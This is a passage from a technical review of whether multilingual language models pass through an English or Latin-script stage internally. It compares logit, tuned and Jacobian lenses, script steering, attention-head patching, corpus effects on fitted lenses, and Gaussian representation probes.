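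The selection method picks units that respond to few languages, so it tends to leave out units that represent a concept in many languages, whereas the patching experiment copies whole hidden states. Both results could therefore be correct if a model has one set of units for the script and another for the concept of a flower.

The Serbian results in Karne (2026), *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, support this explanation. In Gemma-3-27B, changing the alphabet of Serbian text preserved more of the active features than paraphrasing an English sentence did (0.73 against 0.63). This analysis included all active features, not only those associated with a language. Karne also notes that romanized text is largely artificial and rare in training data, while people write Serbian in both alphabets. Some of the separation that Verma and colleagues found may therefore come from unfamiliar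 spellings rather than from the Latin alphabet itself.

### Switching between scripts

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov and colleagues tested whether Latin letters also appear when neither the input nor the output uses them. They asked models to rewrite about 130 Malayalam words in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek letters. In the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Latin spellings appeared for all five target scripts, and more often than Saji and colleagues had found in translation, copying and cloze tasks. The same held for Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and two Aya-Expanse models, and for Greek source words.

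Transliteration, however, depends on pronunciation. A model needs some representation of how the Malayalam word for "tiger" is pronounced before it can write the word in Devanagari, and the lens may decode that representation as Latin letters because the vocabulary has so many Latin-letter tokens. Gurgurov and colleagues compare this to how people use pronunciation as a bridge between scripts. They treat the lens result as evidence of what one can decode, not of what causes the output.

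To study what causes the choice of script, the researchers averaged the hidden states for 900 sentences in native script and for the same sentences in Latin letters, separately for Hindi and Arabic. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for each layer. They then steered the model by adding this direction to its hidden states as it wrote. At moderate strength, steering switched the script of most answers, but it worked more reliably from Latin to native script than the other way around. In one example, the steered model answered a Devanagari question about time management in Hindi written with Latin letters.

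Steering other languages toward Latin with the average of the Hindi and Arabic directions changed many scripts that weren't used to calculate it, including Cyrillic, Greek and Thai. Steering away from Latin led to no single script. Polish sometimes drifted toward Cyrillic, Indonesian toward Thai and French toward Arabic. The direction therefore seems to distinguish Latin from all other scripts.

The next step was to find the parts of the model that choose the script. Gurgurov and colleagues looked at attention heads, the components of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For 50 pairs of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, they copied the output of one head at a time from a native-script run into a Latin-script run, or the other way round. They then measured the change in

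$$m = \log \sum_{t \in V_{\text{nat}}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in V_{\text{lat}}} e^{z_t}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and $V_{\text{nat}}$ and $V_{\text{lat}}$ are the tokens that begin with a native-script or a Latin letter. The model is more likely to start with a native letter when $m$ is positive.

A few heads in the later layers had large effects when copied from native runs into Latin runs. In the opposite direction, many heads had small effects and none stood out. The researchers then copied the five strongest heads together while the model answered 70 new prompts.

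| Direction of the switch | First token only | Every token |
|---|---|---|
| From Latin letters to Devanagari | 36% | 100% |
| From Devanagari to Latin letters | 4% | 77% |

Copying five random heads never switched the script, and copying only the top three usually failed to. The difference between the two columns means the heads influence the script throughout the answer rather than setting it once at the beginning.

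The same heads worked for most of the other languages tested, including Russian and Japanese. Larger models gave weaker results, which Gurgurov and colleagues attribute to a mechanism spread over more heads than they copied.

### Why Latin and non-Latin output differ

Gurgurov and colleagues interpret Latin script as the model's default, which needs no special signal, whereas writing in Devanagari needs a signal from a small group of heads. An invented example shows how this could produce the asymmetry. Suppose that $m$ is −1 by default, so the model leans toward Latin letters. A prompt in Devanagari adds 3 through those heads and 1.5 through the rest of the network, which brings $m$ to 3.5, and the model writes in Devanagari.

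Copying those heads into a Latin run raises $m$ from −1 to 2 and switches the output to Devanagari. Replacing the heads in the Devanagari run with their Latin counterparts lowers $m$ from 3.5 to 0.5, but the model still writes in Devanagari because the rest of the network continues to respond to the prompt.

Another test fits this explanation. When the researchers set the outputs of the top ten heads to zero, 20% of the answers to native-script prompts switched to Latin letters, while none of the answers to Latin prompts switched to native script. But the other 80% of answers to native-script prompts did not change, so these heads are not the only source of native script. The default is also fairly weak if most answers do not switch to it.

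The method of choosing heads may exaggerate the asymmetry. Gurgurov and colleagues ranked each head by the sum of its effects in both directions. Since the effects toward native script were much larger, they largely determined the ranking. The second row of the table therefore shows how well heads that mostly promote native script can produce Latin, not how well the five best heads for Latin would do. Because no head stood out for its effect toward Latin, choosing heads by that effect alone might not have changed the result much.

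The success rates also measure only the script, so an answer in English would count as a successful switch to Latin letters, just like an answer in romanized Hindi. The printed examples suggest that the model usually did not switch to English. A Russian request for a poem produced romanized Russian, and a Greek question about food produced romanized Greek. But the model did not always answer in the language of the request, since a Marathi request for a story produced romanized Hindi.

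### A script bias on top of an English one

Latent romanization cannot explain the English phase in Wendler and colleagues' curves, because their Chinese experiment counted "flower" as English, and "flower" is not a romanized spelling of 花. Chinese is also the only language in which Saji and colleagues found no latent romanization, yet it has a clear English phase.

The timing also doesn't fit the idea that these Latin-letter readings are the target word in another script. Wendler and colleagues measured the first token of the answer, where Saji and colleagues rarely found Latin spellings of the target word. Those spellings also appear in later layers than the English words do. When Llama-2-13B translated "door" into Arabic, the lens returned "door" or "gate" at the start of the answer from layer 20 to about layer 35. "Bab", the Latin spelling of the Arabic word, appeared only around layer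 36, just before the model switched to its final output.

In another experiment, which separates language from script more directly, Saji and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B to translate French words into Indian languages, either in native script or in Latin letters. The target word appeared one or two layers earlier in Latin letters than in native script. They take this as a sign that romanization makes the target language easier to reach, but a Latin spelling may also have more possible first tokens than a native one, which would raise its score sooner.

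English appeared in the middle layers and lasted until the final few layers in both versions. When the target was "phool", both it and "flower" were in Latin letters, so a preference for that script alone cannot explain why "flower" came first. The explanation still requires a bias toward English vocabulary or English-like concepts, either in the model or in the unembedding matrix.

The evidence therefore supports a separate bias toward Latin script, strongest late in the network and in the later pieces of a word. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey co-written by two of the *RomanLens* researchers, calls latent romanization a "nascent" observation, which seems fair given the missing baseline. The steering and patching results make a Latin default more credible, but they only show how a model selects its output script and don't establish that it first spells each word in Latin letters.

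The effect on an estimate of latent language depends on the scoring method. A score for one known English word is mostly reliable, except when the target word's Latin spelling begins like the English word, as with "nos" and "nose". A method that labels every Latin-letter fragment as English could count the end of a Hindi word as an English phase. Comparing each fragment with the romanized spelling of the word the model goes on to write would catch many of these errors.

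## Does a trained lens remove the bias or write in the answer?

The logit lens can misread a hidden state if an earlier layer represents information in a different format from the last layer, and a lean toward English could be one of the errors. A fitted lens is meant to correct this by converting the hidden state to the last layer's format before decoding it. Researchers estimate the conversion from a text corpus, so the reading depends on what they train or calculate it to do, and possibly on the language of the corpus.

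### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct two faults of the logit lens. The first is that the logit lens does not account for how hidden states drift between layers. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, they compared the layers' covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate of the hidden states varies and which coordinates vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less alike their matrices were, and the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. The second fault is that the logit lens leaves out the updates that later layers make, which need not average to zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, the model may rely on that vector, but the logit lens omits it.

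The tuned lens has a matrix $A_\ell$ to correct the drift and a vector $b_\ell$ to supply the constant, with a separate pair for each layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

A matrix and a constant vector together make an affine map. For the smallest Llama-2 model, the matrix for one layer would have about 17 million entries. The model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix stay the same. Training starts from a map that changes nothing, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens, and then adjusts the map to minimize

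$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_\ell(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, $x$ is a stretch of text, $p$ is the model's final distribution over the next token, and $q_\ell$ is the distribution from the lens at layer $\ell$. The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the correct next token, so learning facts that this prediction does not reflect would not lower its loss.

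The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in all the models that Belrose and colleagues tested, and it was much less biased toward particular tokens. To measure the logit lens's bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged its distributions over a large sample of text and compared the result with the model's average final distribution. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the logit lens typically gave the tokens the model predicts 16 to 32 times too little probability. The logit lens works badly on GPT-Neo, so its bias in Llama-2 may be much smaller.

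The logit lens also works badly on BLOOM, where its top token is often just the input token in more than half the layers. A lens that returns the input token will show the language of the text, whatever the model is computing. This casts doubt on *LinguaMap*'s finding of very little English in Bloom-7.1B when the whole prompt was in another language, which seemed to count against a built-in English bias.

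The tuned lens does not correct for vocabulary coverage because it decodes with the same unembedding matrix as the logit lens. A word without its own token still gets its score from the tokens it is split into.

### Could the tuned lens erase an English stage?

Wendler and colleagues decided against the tuned lens for their Llama-2 experiment. It is trained to map internal states to the model's final, non-English prediction even if those states correspond to English, so they expected it to "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. Saji and colleagues avoided it because a map that aligns hidden states with an answer in Hindi script might hide Latin-letter spellings that come before it. Both teams chose the logit lens instead without testing these concerns, though later work has compared the two lenses with a probe that decodes no tokens.

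A small invented example shows how the erasure could work. Suppose that a hidden state has three coordinates:

- $c$ is the strength of the concept "flower".
- $g$ is a lean toward English words (negative) or Chinese words (positive).
- $t$ is the language in which the answer is due, −1 for English and 1 for Chinese.

The row for "flower" in the unembedding matrix is (1, −1, 0) and the row for 花 is (1, 1, 0). Ignoring normalization, "flower" therefore scores $c - g$ and 花 scores $c + g$, and $t$ affects neither score.

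In a middle layer, the "fleur" prompt produces the state (3, −1, 1), which leans toward English even though the answer should be in Chinese. The logit lens scores "flower" at 4 and 花 at 2. The remaining layers add $1 + t$ to $g$, which changes $g$ from −1 to 1 if the answer should be in Chinese and leaves it at −1 if the answer should be in English.

The tuned lens can learn this rule exactly, because adding $t$ and a constant is an affine map. It then gives "flower" a score of 2 and 花 a score of 4, so the English stage disappears from the plot even though $g$ is still −1 in the hidden state. The same map would work equally well for "mountain" and 山, because it changes only the lean and not the concept.

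Belrose and colleagues' causal test of their lens does not answer this objection. They found directions in the hidden state that strongly affect the tuned lens, and removing them also tends to affect the model's output strongly. In the example, $t$ would pass this test because the lens and the model both depend on it, even though the English lean is still missing from the reading.

The objection also follows from what it means for a lens to be unbiased. Belrose and colleagues call a lens unbiased if, averaged over a set of texts, it gives every token the same probability as the final layer does. Adding up the English tokens gives

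$$\mathbb{E}\left[q_\ell(\text{English})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[p(\text{English})\right]$$

Suppose all the texts are in Chinese and English tokens receive 1% of the final probability. An unbiased lens would have to give English tokens 1% on average at every layer, so the averaged curve could not show an English phase, whatever happened inside the model. The real tuned lens is only approximately unbiased, and only on text like the text used to fit it, but the closer it is to unbiased, the less it can reveal about a detour through English.

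### What a shared map cannot erase

The tuned lens applies the same affine map to every hidden state at a given layer, and the map has no access to the prompt. It can change an output that favors English into one that favors Chinese only if the hidden state already indicates, in a form the map can use, that the answer should be in Chinese.

Suppose $t$ is still 0 in some early layer. A prompt that calls for "flower" and a prompt that calls for 花 then produce the same state, (3, −1, 0), so any map gives both the same reading. The loss is lowest when the lens reproduces the average of the final distributions that follow this state in the fitting corpus. If 90% of these cases end in "flower" and the rest in 花, the lens gives "flower" a probability of about 0.9, so the English reading survives. If the proportions are reversed, the lens gives 花 a probability of about 0.9.

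Real models may have such layers. In Gemma-3-4b, Qian and Scherrer found that the choice of target language comes only after the content of the sentence. In the layers before that choice, a tuned lens could show English if it was fitted on mostly English text, or Chinese if it was fitted on Chinese text.

If a tuned-lens plot shows no English, that is only weak evidence that the model has no English stage. If the plot does show English, it is better evidence of an English stage when the lens was trained on text in the output language, because that training would have pushed the lens away from English. If the lens was trained on English text, the plot could simply reflect what usually follows such states in that text. Belrose and colleagues trained their lens for BLOOM, a multilingual model, on the Pile, which is mostly English, because BLOOM's validation data were not public.

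Some evidence from other tasks suggests that the tuned lens hides intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied prompts with an unstated step, such as one asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, where the model has to work out "spider" without writing it. They found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on such prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying how models work internally, repeats this finding and describes the tuned lens as a tool for finding what a model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing. The review relies on Gurnee and colleagues' evidence and adds no independent test.

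### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, proposed a fitted lens that does not train on the model's predictions. They measure how the final hidden state responds to a small change in an intermediate one. A matrix called the Jacobian records this response, with one entry for the effect of each intermediate coordinate on each final coordinate. They average it over many contexts:

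$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\; i \le k}\; \frac{\partial h_k^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}}$$

In this formula, $x$ is a prompt, $L$ is the last layer, $i$ is the position of the intermediate state and $k$ is the same position or any later one, so the average includes effects on words that the model might write later. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's normal readout:

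$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The result is a list of words that such a state would make the model more likely to produce, on average across contexts. If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The two methods give similar readings in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens returns meaningful words in earlier layers where the logit lens does not. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens also gives mostly noise.

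In the flower example, the remaining layers add $1 + t$ to $g$. The Jacobian includes the effect of $t$ but not the constant 1, because a constant does not change with the state. The three lenses therefore give different readings of the same state (3, −1, 1).

| Lens | Value of $g$ after the map | "flower" | 花 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | −1 | 4 | 2 | English |
| Jacobian lens | 0 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
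| Tuned lens | 1 | 2 | 4 | Chinese |

Real networks are more complex, but the example shows that the Jacobian lens can also remove part of a lean toward English. The lens estimates what later layers tend to do with a state, which includes changing its language.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a Chinese prompt asking for the antonym of 小 ("small"), which the model answered with 大 ("big"). In the intermediate layers, the lens returned "big", "bigger" and the word "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. The researchers then swapped the parts of the hidden states along the lens's vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the output changed from 大 to 长 ("long"). They concluded that the model in some sense "thinks in English" in these layers and separately represents the language of its answer.

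The exchange makes this stronger evidence than a reading alone, because it shows that the model uses something in those directions to produce its Chinese answer. It does not show that the model uses the English part. In the example above, the rows for "flower" and 花 differ in $g$ but have the same value for $c$. Exchanging one English word for another would also change the concept, and the Chinese output could follow the concept without using the English lean. Repeating the exchange with the lens's vectors for 大 and 长 would test this. If it worked equally well, English would have no special role in this prompt.

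Another of their experiments raises doubts about the role of the word "Chinese". They gave the model eight passages without naming the language and swapped the lens's vector for each passage's language with the vector for another. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" on a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. A language name in the lens's readings therefore does not necessarily determine the language of the output. However, the swap covered only the words of the question, so the model could still have used information from the passage itself.

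The vocabulary limits this lens as well. Each of its vectors belongs to one token, so in its basic form it cannot return a concept that has no single-token name. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* reports that the informative readings in Qwen are often Chinese tokens, and attributes this to how much information a Chinese character can hold. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, found Chinese characters for "what does this mean" that seem to play a causal role when the model processes ambiguous sentences. English needs several words for that idea. If the vocabulary has a single token for it only in Chinese, the lens can return only the Chinese version, even if the hidden state favours neither language.

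### Changing only the fitting corpus

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, tested whether a lens's readings depend on the text used to fit it, a dependence they call corpus conditionality. They kept the model's hidden states the same and changed only that text, so any difference between readings had to come from the lens.

They used two models of similar size, Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba and Ministral-3-8B from the French company Mistral. They computed each Jacobian lens in the main comparison by averaging over 100 texts in one language from C4, a large collection of web pages. They then applied the lenses to the last token of each of 80 prompts, at layers 21, 24, 26 and 29 of Qwen and layers 22, 26, 28 and 31 of Ministral. They also fitted English and German lenses on Qwen and compared them on 90 prompts.

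Two lenses could differ because 100 texts are a small sample. To measure how much the readings change when the language stays the same, He and colleagues fitted two lenses per language on Ministral, using separate sets of 100 texts. The table gives the share of prompts for which two lenses returned different top tokens, from the earliest tested layer to the latest.

| Lenses compared | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest layer |
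|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Ministral, English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral, Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen, English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |

On Ministral, changing the language of the corpus altered the top token for 64 to 100% of prompts, while changing the texts within a language altered it for only 1 to 10%. Sampling noise cannot explain a gap this large. Qwen had only one fit per language, so this comparison isn't possible there, but lenses fitted on 300 texts differed about as often as those fitted on 100.

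The German result shows that the effect does not depend on a difference in script. He et al. excluded cognates, and the English and German lenses still returned different tokens for most prompts in the earlier layers. With 300 texts per lens, the two lenses differed on 87% of prompts at the earliest layer.

The effect also appears with ridge translators, which are linear maps related to the tuned lens. He et al. fitted these on English and on Chinese text, and the two versions differed on 91%, 94%, 78% and 24% of the Qwen prompts at the four layers. The method matters too, since a Jacobian lens and a ridge translator fitted on the same English corpus differed on 49% to 92% of prompts.

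### Different tokens or different languages?

Two lenses can return different top tokens in the same language, such as "London" and "city". To test whether the corpus changes the apparent language, He and colleagues recorded which script appeared most often across the layers for each Qwen prompt. On 39 of the 80 prompts, the most common script was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. For these prompts, a researcher would have identified English or Chinese as the latent language depending only on the text used to fit the lens. This disagreement was less frequent with 300 texts per lens, so the small corpus may explain some of it.

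He and colleagues included control prompts for which the expected answer is a digit or a proper noun with the same token in both languages, and these showed no split. The Chinese lens therefore does not simply return Chinese characters for every state, and the corpus seems to matter mainly when the model's vocabulary includes alternative translations.

For example, one prompt says in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing and asks for the capital of the United Kingdom. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned 伦敦, the Chinese word for London, from the same hidden state. Both outputs are correct, but they suggest different latent languages.

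The averaging in the Jacobian lens could produce this difference. Suppose that the later layers use the context to decide how to express a concept, so that a concept of strength $c$ adds $c$ to the Chinese lean $g$ in Chinese text and subtracts $c$ from it in English text. The response of $g$ to the concept is then 1 in Chinese text and −1 in English text. If a share $p$ of the fitting corpus is Chinese, the average response is

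$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot (-1) = 2p - 1$$

For a concept of strength 3, a lens fitted on Chinese text adds 3 to the Chinese lean, and one fitted on English text subtracts 3. A lens fitted on a balanced corpus adds nothing, but it is not neutral, because it only averages these two opposite effects. The model never uses that average, since every real prompt has a context. This explanation is speculative, and He and colleagues do not test it.

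The results from He and colleagues weaken the inference from the antonym prompt. If the 1,000 prompts behind that lens were mostly English, as pretraining text usually is, the corpus could have favoured "big" over 大. But they did not test a Claude model, and a lens averaged over ten times as many texts may be less sensitive to the choice of corpus. Fitting one Jacobian lens for Qwen on 100 texts took them about 11 hours on a graphics processor, so they estimate that 1,000 texts would take about 110. Fitting one lens on English text and another on Chinese text would still be worthwhile before concluding that a model thinks in English, because an English reading that appears with both lenses would be much harder to attribute to the corpus.

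The logit lens is not fitted to a corpus, so this problem does not directly affect Wendler and colleagues' curves. Llama-2's mostly English training did, however, shape the readout.

### What the differing readings have in common

"London" and 伦敦 have separate rows in the unembedding matrix, so a list of top tokens treats them as unrelated. He and colleagues developed a method, also called Sparse Readout Prism, to find what such rows share. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. For the row $u_v$ of token $v$, this gives

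$$u_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\, d_i + r_v$$

where $\mu$ is the average row, each $d_i$ is a direction called a feature, $z_{v,i}$ is how much of that feature the row contains, and $r_v$ is the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild. If $\tilde{h}$ is the hidden state after the lens has transformed it, feature $i$ contributes $z_{v,i}\,(\tilde{h} \cdot d_i)$ to the token's score. He and colleagues trained the dictionary on the rows of the unembedding matrix, with some English text to give more weight to tokens that the model often predicts. They chose that text independently of the lenses, so the same features can explain readings from an English lens and a Chinese one.

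Features can distinguish meanings that share a token. In Qwen3.5-2B, the score for "bug" depends more on insect features in a sentence about insects and more on software features in a sentence about programming. In a test of Qwen3.5-9B on 20 ambiguous words, eight features per meaning identified the right meaning with an average accuracy of 92%, compared with 41% after the researchers shuffled the training labels.

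He and colleagues call the feature that contributes most to a token's score the dominant one. "London" and 伦敦 had the same dominant feature. At layer 26 of Qwen, the two lenses' top tokens shared a dominant feature on 75% of all prompts, although the tokens themselves differed on 51%. The 75% includes prompts on which both lenses returned the same token, which makes a match much more likely. When the top tokens differed, the dominant feature matched in 44% of cases for Qwen and 60 to 61% for Ministral, across all tested layers.

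The similarity extended beyond one feature. Cosine similarity compares the full lists of contributions, with a score of 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. English and Chinese lenses averaged about 0.70 on both models, and the average stayed above 0.50 with the dominant features removed. Two lenses fitted in the same language on Ministral scored 0.98 to 0.99, while readings for different concepts from the same type of task scored below 0.10.

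These results suggest that the fitting corpus often changes the language of a reading more than its concept, which fits a concept space better than a model that computes in English words. But in more than half of the Qwen cases where the tokens differed, the dominant features differed too, so translation does not explain all of the disagreement. Some features also respond to capital letters or leading spaces, so two readings can share a feature without sharing a meaning. Such features probably do not explain most of the overlap, because similarity between different concepts was low. The overlap is also weaker earlier in the network. At layer 21 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses had the same dominant feature on only 26% of prompts, so the choice of corpus may affect both the concept and the language of the reading at that layer.

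## Do different probes agree about the same hidden state?

Every lens, fitted or not, multiplies a hidden state by the unembedding matrix, so its reading depends on which words have their own tokens. A representation probe instead compares the hidden state with states that the same layer produces for text in known languages, and assigns the hidden state to the language whose states it most resembles.

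### Fitting one Gaussian per language

To build such a probe, a researcher runs sentences in each candidate language through the model and collects the hidden states at one layer. These states have thousands of coordinates, so the researcher first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the states vary most, and keeps enough directions to account for, say, 98% of the variance. For each language $\ell$, the researcher then computes the states' mean $\mu_\ell$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$, which describes how they spread around the mean. Together these define a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, with density $\mathcal{N}(h; \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)$ at the point $h$. A set of such Gaussians is a Gaussian mixture model.

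If all languages are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a new state $h$ belongs to language $\ell$, known as the posterior:

$$P(\ell \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h; \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} \mathcal{N}(h; \mu_{\ell'}, \Sigma_{\ell'})}$$

Suppose there is only one coordinate, English states have a mean of 0, French states have a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. For a state at 1.5, the English density is larger by a factor of

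$$\frac{e^{-1.5^2/2}}{e^{-2.5^2/2}} = e^{2} \approx 7.4$$

so the posterior is 88% English and 12% French.

The most probable language is not always the one with the nearest mean. If the French states have a standard deviation of 3, a state at −3 gets a posterior of 66% French, although it is 3 away from the English mean and 7 away from the French one. The state would be an extreme outlier among English states but only moderately unusual among French ones. Because the posteriors have to sum to one, a language with widely scattered states can therefore get a high posterior for states that resemble no language.

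Small differences also add up across coordinates, so a result can be confident even when the languages are not far apart in any one direction. If 100 independent coordinates each favour English by 0.05 on the log scale, the total is 5 and the posterior is over 99% English.

### No sign of English in mGPT and BLOOM

Shani and Basirat (2025) introduced this probe in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* because they distrusted decoding. They object that training fits the unembedding matrix only to final hidden states. They also think treating token probabilities as a "working language" oversimplifies processing that is spread over many numbers and need not consist of words.

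The researchers tested mGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, and a version of BLOOM with 1.7 billion. Both have 24 layers and multilingual training data. They used the same 100 sentences in nine languages, including Czech and Icelandic, which are not in either model's training data. When a tokenizer split a word, they averaged the hidden states of its pieces. If the models translated everything into English internally, many words from other languages should have fallen into the English region.

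The hidden states separated clearly by language in the early and late layers and overlapped in the middle layers (3 to 14 of mGPT and 5 to 18 of BLOOM). Even there, the probe assigned at most 4.8% of any other language's words to English in mGPT and 2.6% in BLOOM. Shani and Basirat concluded that the models have a shared space in the middle layers and do not translate into one dominant language.

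They also calculated a dominance score for each language $T$, which is its average posterior on words from the other languages. In the middle layers, most scores were about 0.1, and they took this to mean that each language dominates only about 10% of the others' words. But with nine candidates, a probe that has learned nothing gives every language a posterior of 1/9, or 0.11. At layer 7 of mGPT, the nine scores add up to about 0.95. Since each posterior sums to one, the average posterior of a word's own language must be

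$$1 - \tfrac{8}{9} \times 0.95 \approx 0.16$$

The probe was therefore close to undecided about most words, which is different from confidently assigning a tenth of them to each language.

The change is also strangely abrupt. In BLOOM, the English score rises from 0.00 at layer 4 to 0.10 at layer 5, then falls from 0.10 at layer 18 to 0.01 at layer 19. One possible cause is the PCA step. If a few coordinates have very large values, they can account for 98% of the variance, and PCA then discards other directions that distinguish languages well. This is speculative, because Shani and Basirat do not report how many directions they kept, but it would fit the results of *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025). In that paper, simple linear classifiers identified a hidden state's language with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the input vectors, in all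 six models tested, so overlapping Gaussians do not prove that a layer has lost information about the language.

These findings need not conflict with the English phase in Llama-2. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, applied the logit lens to factual questions and classified the ten most probable tokens at each layer by language. With Chinese questions, English dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama-2-7B, whereas a small BLOOM model gave a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in Latin script. English makes up about 31% of BLOOM's training data, far less than its share of Llama-2's. The logit lens often returns the input token in BLOOM, but that cannot explain why it decodes European words from a Chinese question. Decoding and geometry therefore both suggest that no single language dominates in BLOOM. Researchers have to apply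 both methods to the same states to find out whether the methods themselves disagree.

### Three probes on the same states

Bayazit and colleagues made this comparison on up to 12 models, from GPT-2 to recent multilingual ones, and in up to 27 languages. Developers rarely publish their full training mixtures, so the researchers ranked the models by their accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in many languages. GPT-2-XL scored lowest at 25.9%, followed by Llama-2-7B at 27.7% and Aya-23-8B at 40.1%. The instruction-tuned version of Apertus-8B, an openly documented multilingual model, scored highest at 55.0%.

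For tasks with known answers, they used copying, cloze and translation, and scored each language by its starting tokens. There were 414 prompts each for copying and cloze, in six languages, and 16,146 for translation among nine languages. For open text, they used 882 INCLUDE questions in ten languages other than English, and sentences translated into up to 21 languages from a collection called PUD. Here they took hidden states from five positions starting at the middle of each prompt and applied three probes:

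- The raw logit lens, with short continuations decoded from the hidden states and classified by language.
- A tuned lens, followed by the same decoding and classification. They fitted it on web text in 27 languages, with an equal number of examples from each.
- A Gaussian probe like Shani and Basirat's, fitted on at most 100 prompts per language. It used diagonal covariance matrices, which ignore correlations between coordinates.

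Each probe gives a distribution $q(\ell)$ over the candidate languages. Bayazit and colleagues summarized these distributions with four measures, averaged over prompts. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across languages, and dominance is the highest probability given to any language, $\max_\ell q(\ell)$. The pivot rate is the share of prompts on which the highest-scoring language differs from the language of the task. Agreement is the share of prompts on which two probes have the same highest-scoring language.

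An invented example shows why one number would not be enough. Suppose that two probes give these results for a Turkish sentence:

| Probe | English | Turkish | French | Entropy | Dominance | Pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lens | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Gaussian | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.50 | No |

The probes produce similar and equally uncertain distributions over languages, but they disagree completely about which language scores highest. Low agreement on the top language therefore means little without the dominance figures.

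### The raw lens finds more English

When the answers were known, Llama-2 often kept a relatively high probability for the English word, even when translating between two other languages. This tendency was weaker in the more multilingual Aya-23 and weakest in Apertus, also more multilingual, where the target language's probability also rose earlier. This order fits the models' training, but their tokenizers also differ, so vocabulary coverage may account for part of the difference.

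The results also depended on the task. Copying gave the target language higher and sharper peaks, as one would expect when the word is already in the prompt. Cloze prompts gave lower peaks and more competing languages, especially in Llama-2 and Aya-23.

On the exam questions, the raw lens gave English much more probability than the tuned lens and the Gaussian probe did, and those two favoured the language of the question. The gap between the raw lens and the Gaussian probe was clearest between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers, and it was largest for models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher using the raw lens could conclude that this model works partly in English at those layers, but the Gaussian probe would mostly show the language of the question in the same hidden states.

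Two of the three probes favour the task's language, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because their errors are not independent. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, which in ordinary text is usually in the language of the prompt, so it may hide an intermediate stage in English. English also made up only about 4% of the examples used to fit it. The Gaussian probe learns which language each training sentence is written in. Both learn from data that link a hidden state to the language of the surrounding text, so they would tend to err towards that language.

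The Gaussian probe did not always favour the task's language, and its pattern over the layers differed from model to model:

| Model | Dominance over the layers | Languages other than the question's that scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Drops early, then recovers | English and others |
| Aya-23 | Drops early, then recovers | A marked but temporary rise in English |
| Apertus-8B | Low until a late rise | Almost all non-English |
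| OLMo-2 | High at nearly every layer | No distinctive pattern reported |

Known-answer scoring had found less English in Aya-23 than in Llama-2, but the Gaussian probe, which decodes no tokens, still found a temporary shift toward English in Aya-23. This means that not every English reading comes from the vocabulary, and that the Gaussian probe's results are not simply a weaker version of the lens's.

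Instruction tuning did not systematically increase English, even though the tuning data are often less multilingual. Within each model, the curves were similar for science, social science, and arts questions.

### Low agreement throughout training

The probes might disagree only because a fully trained model has learned to separate several kinds of information. To test this, Bayazit and colleagues compared ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which was trained mainly on English, with ten of Apertus-8B, taken at matching points between about 210 billion and 4 trillion training tokens. They used PUD sentences in 21 languages to compare the Gaussian probe with decoding from the raw lens.

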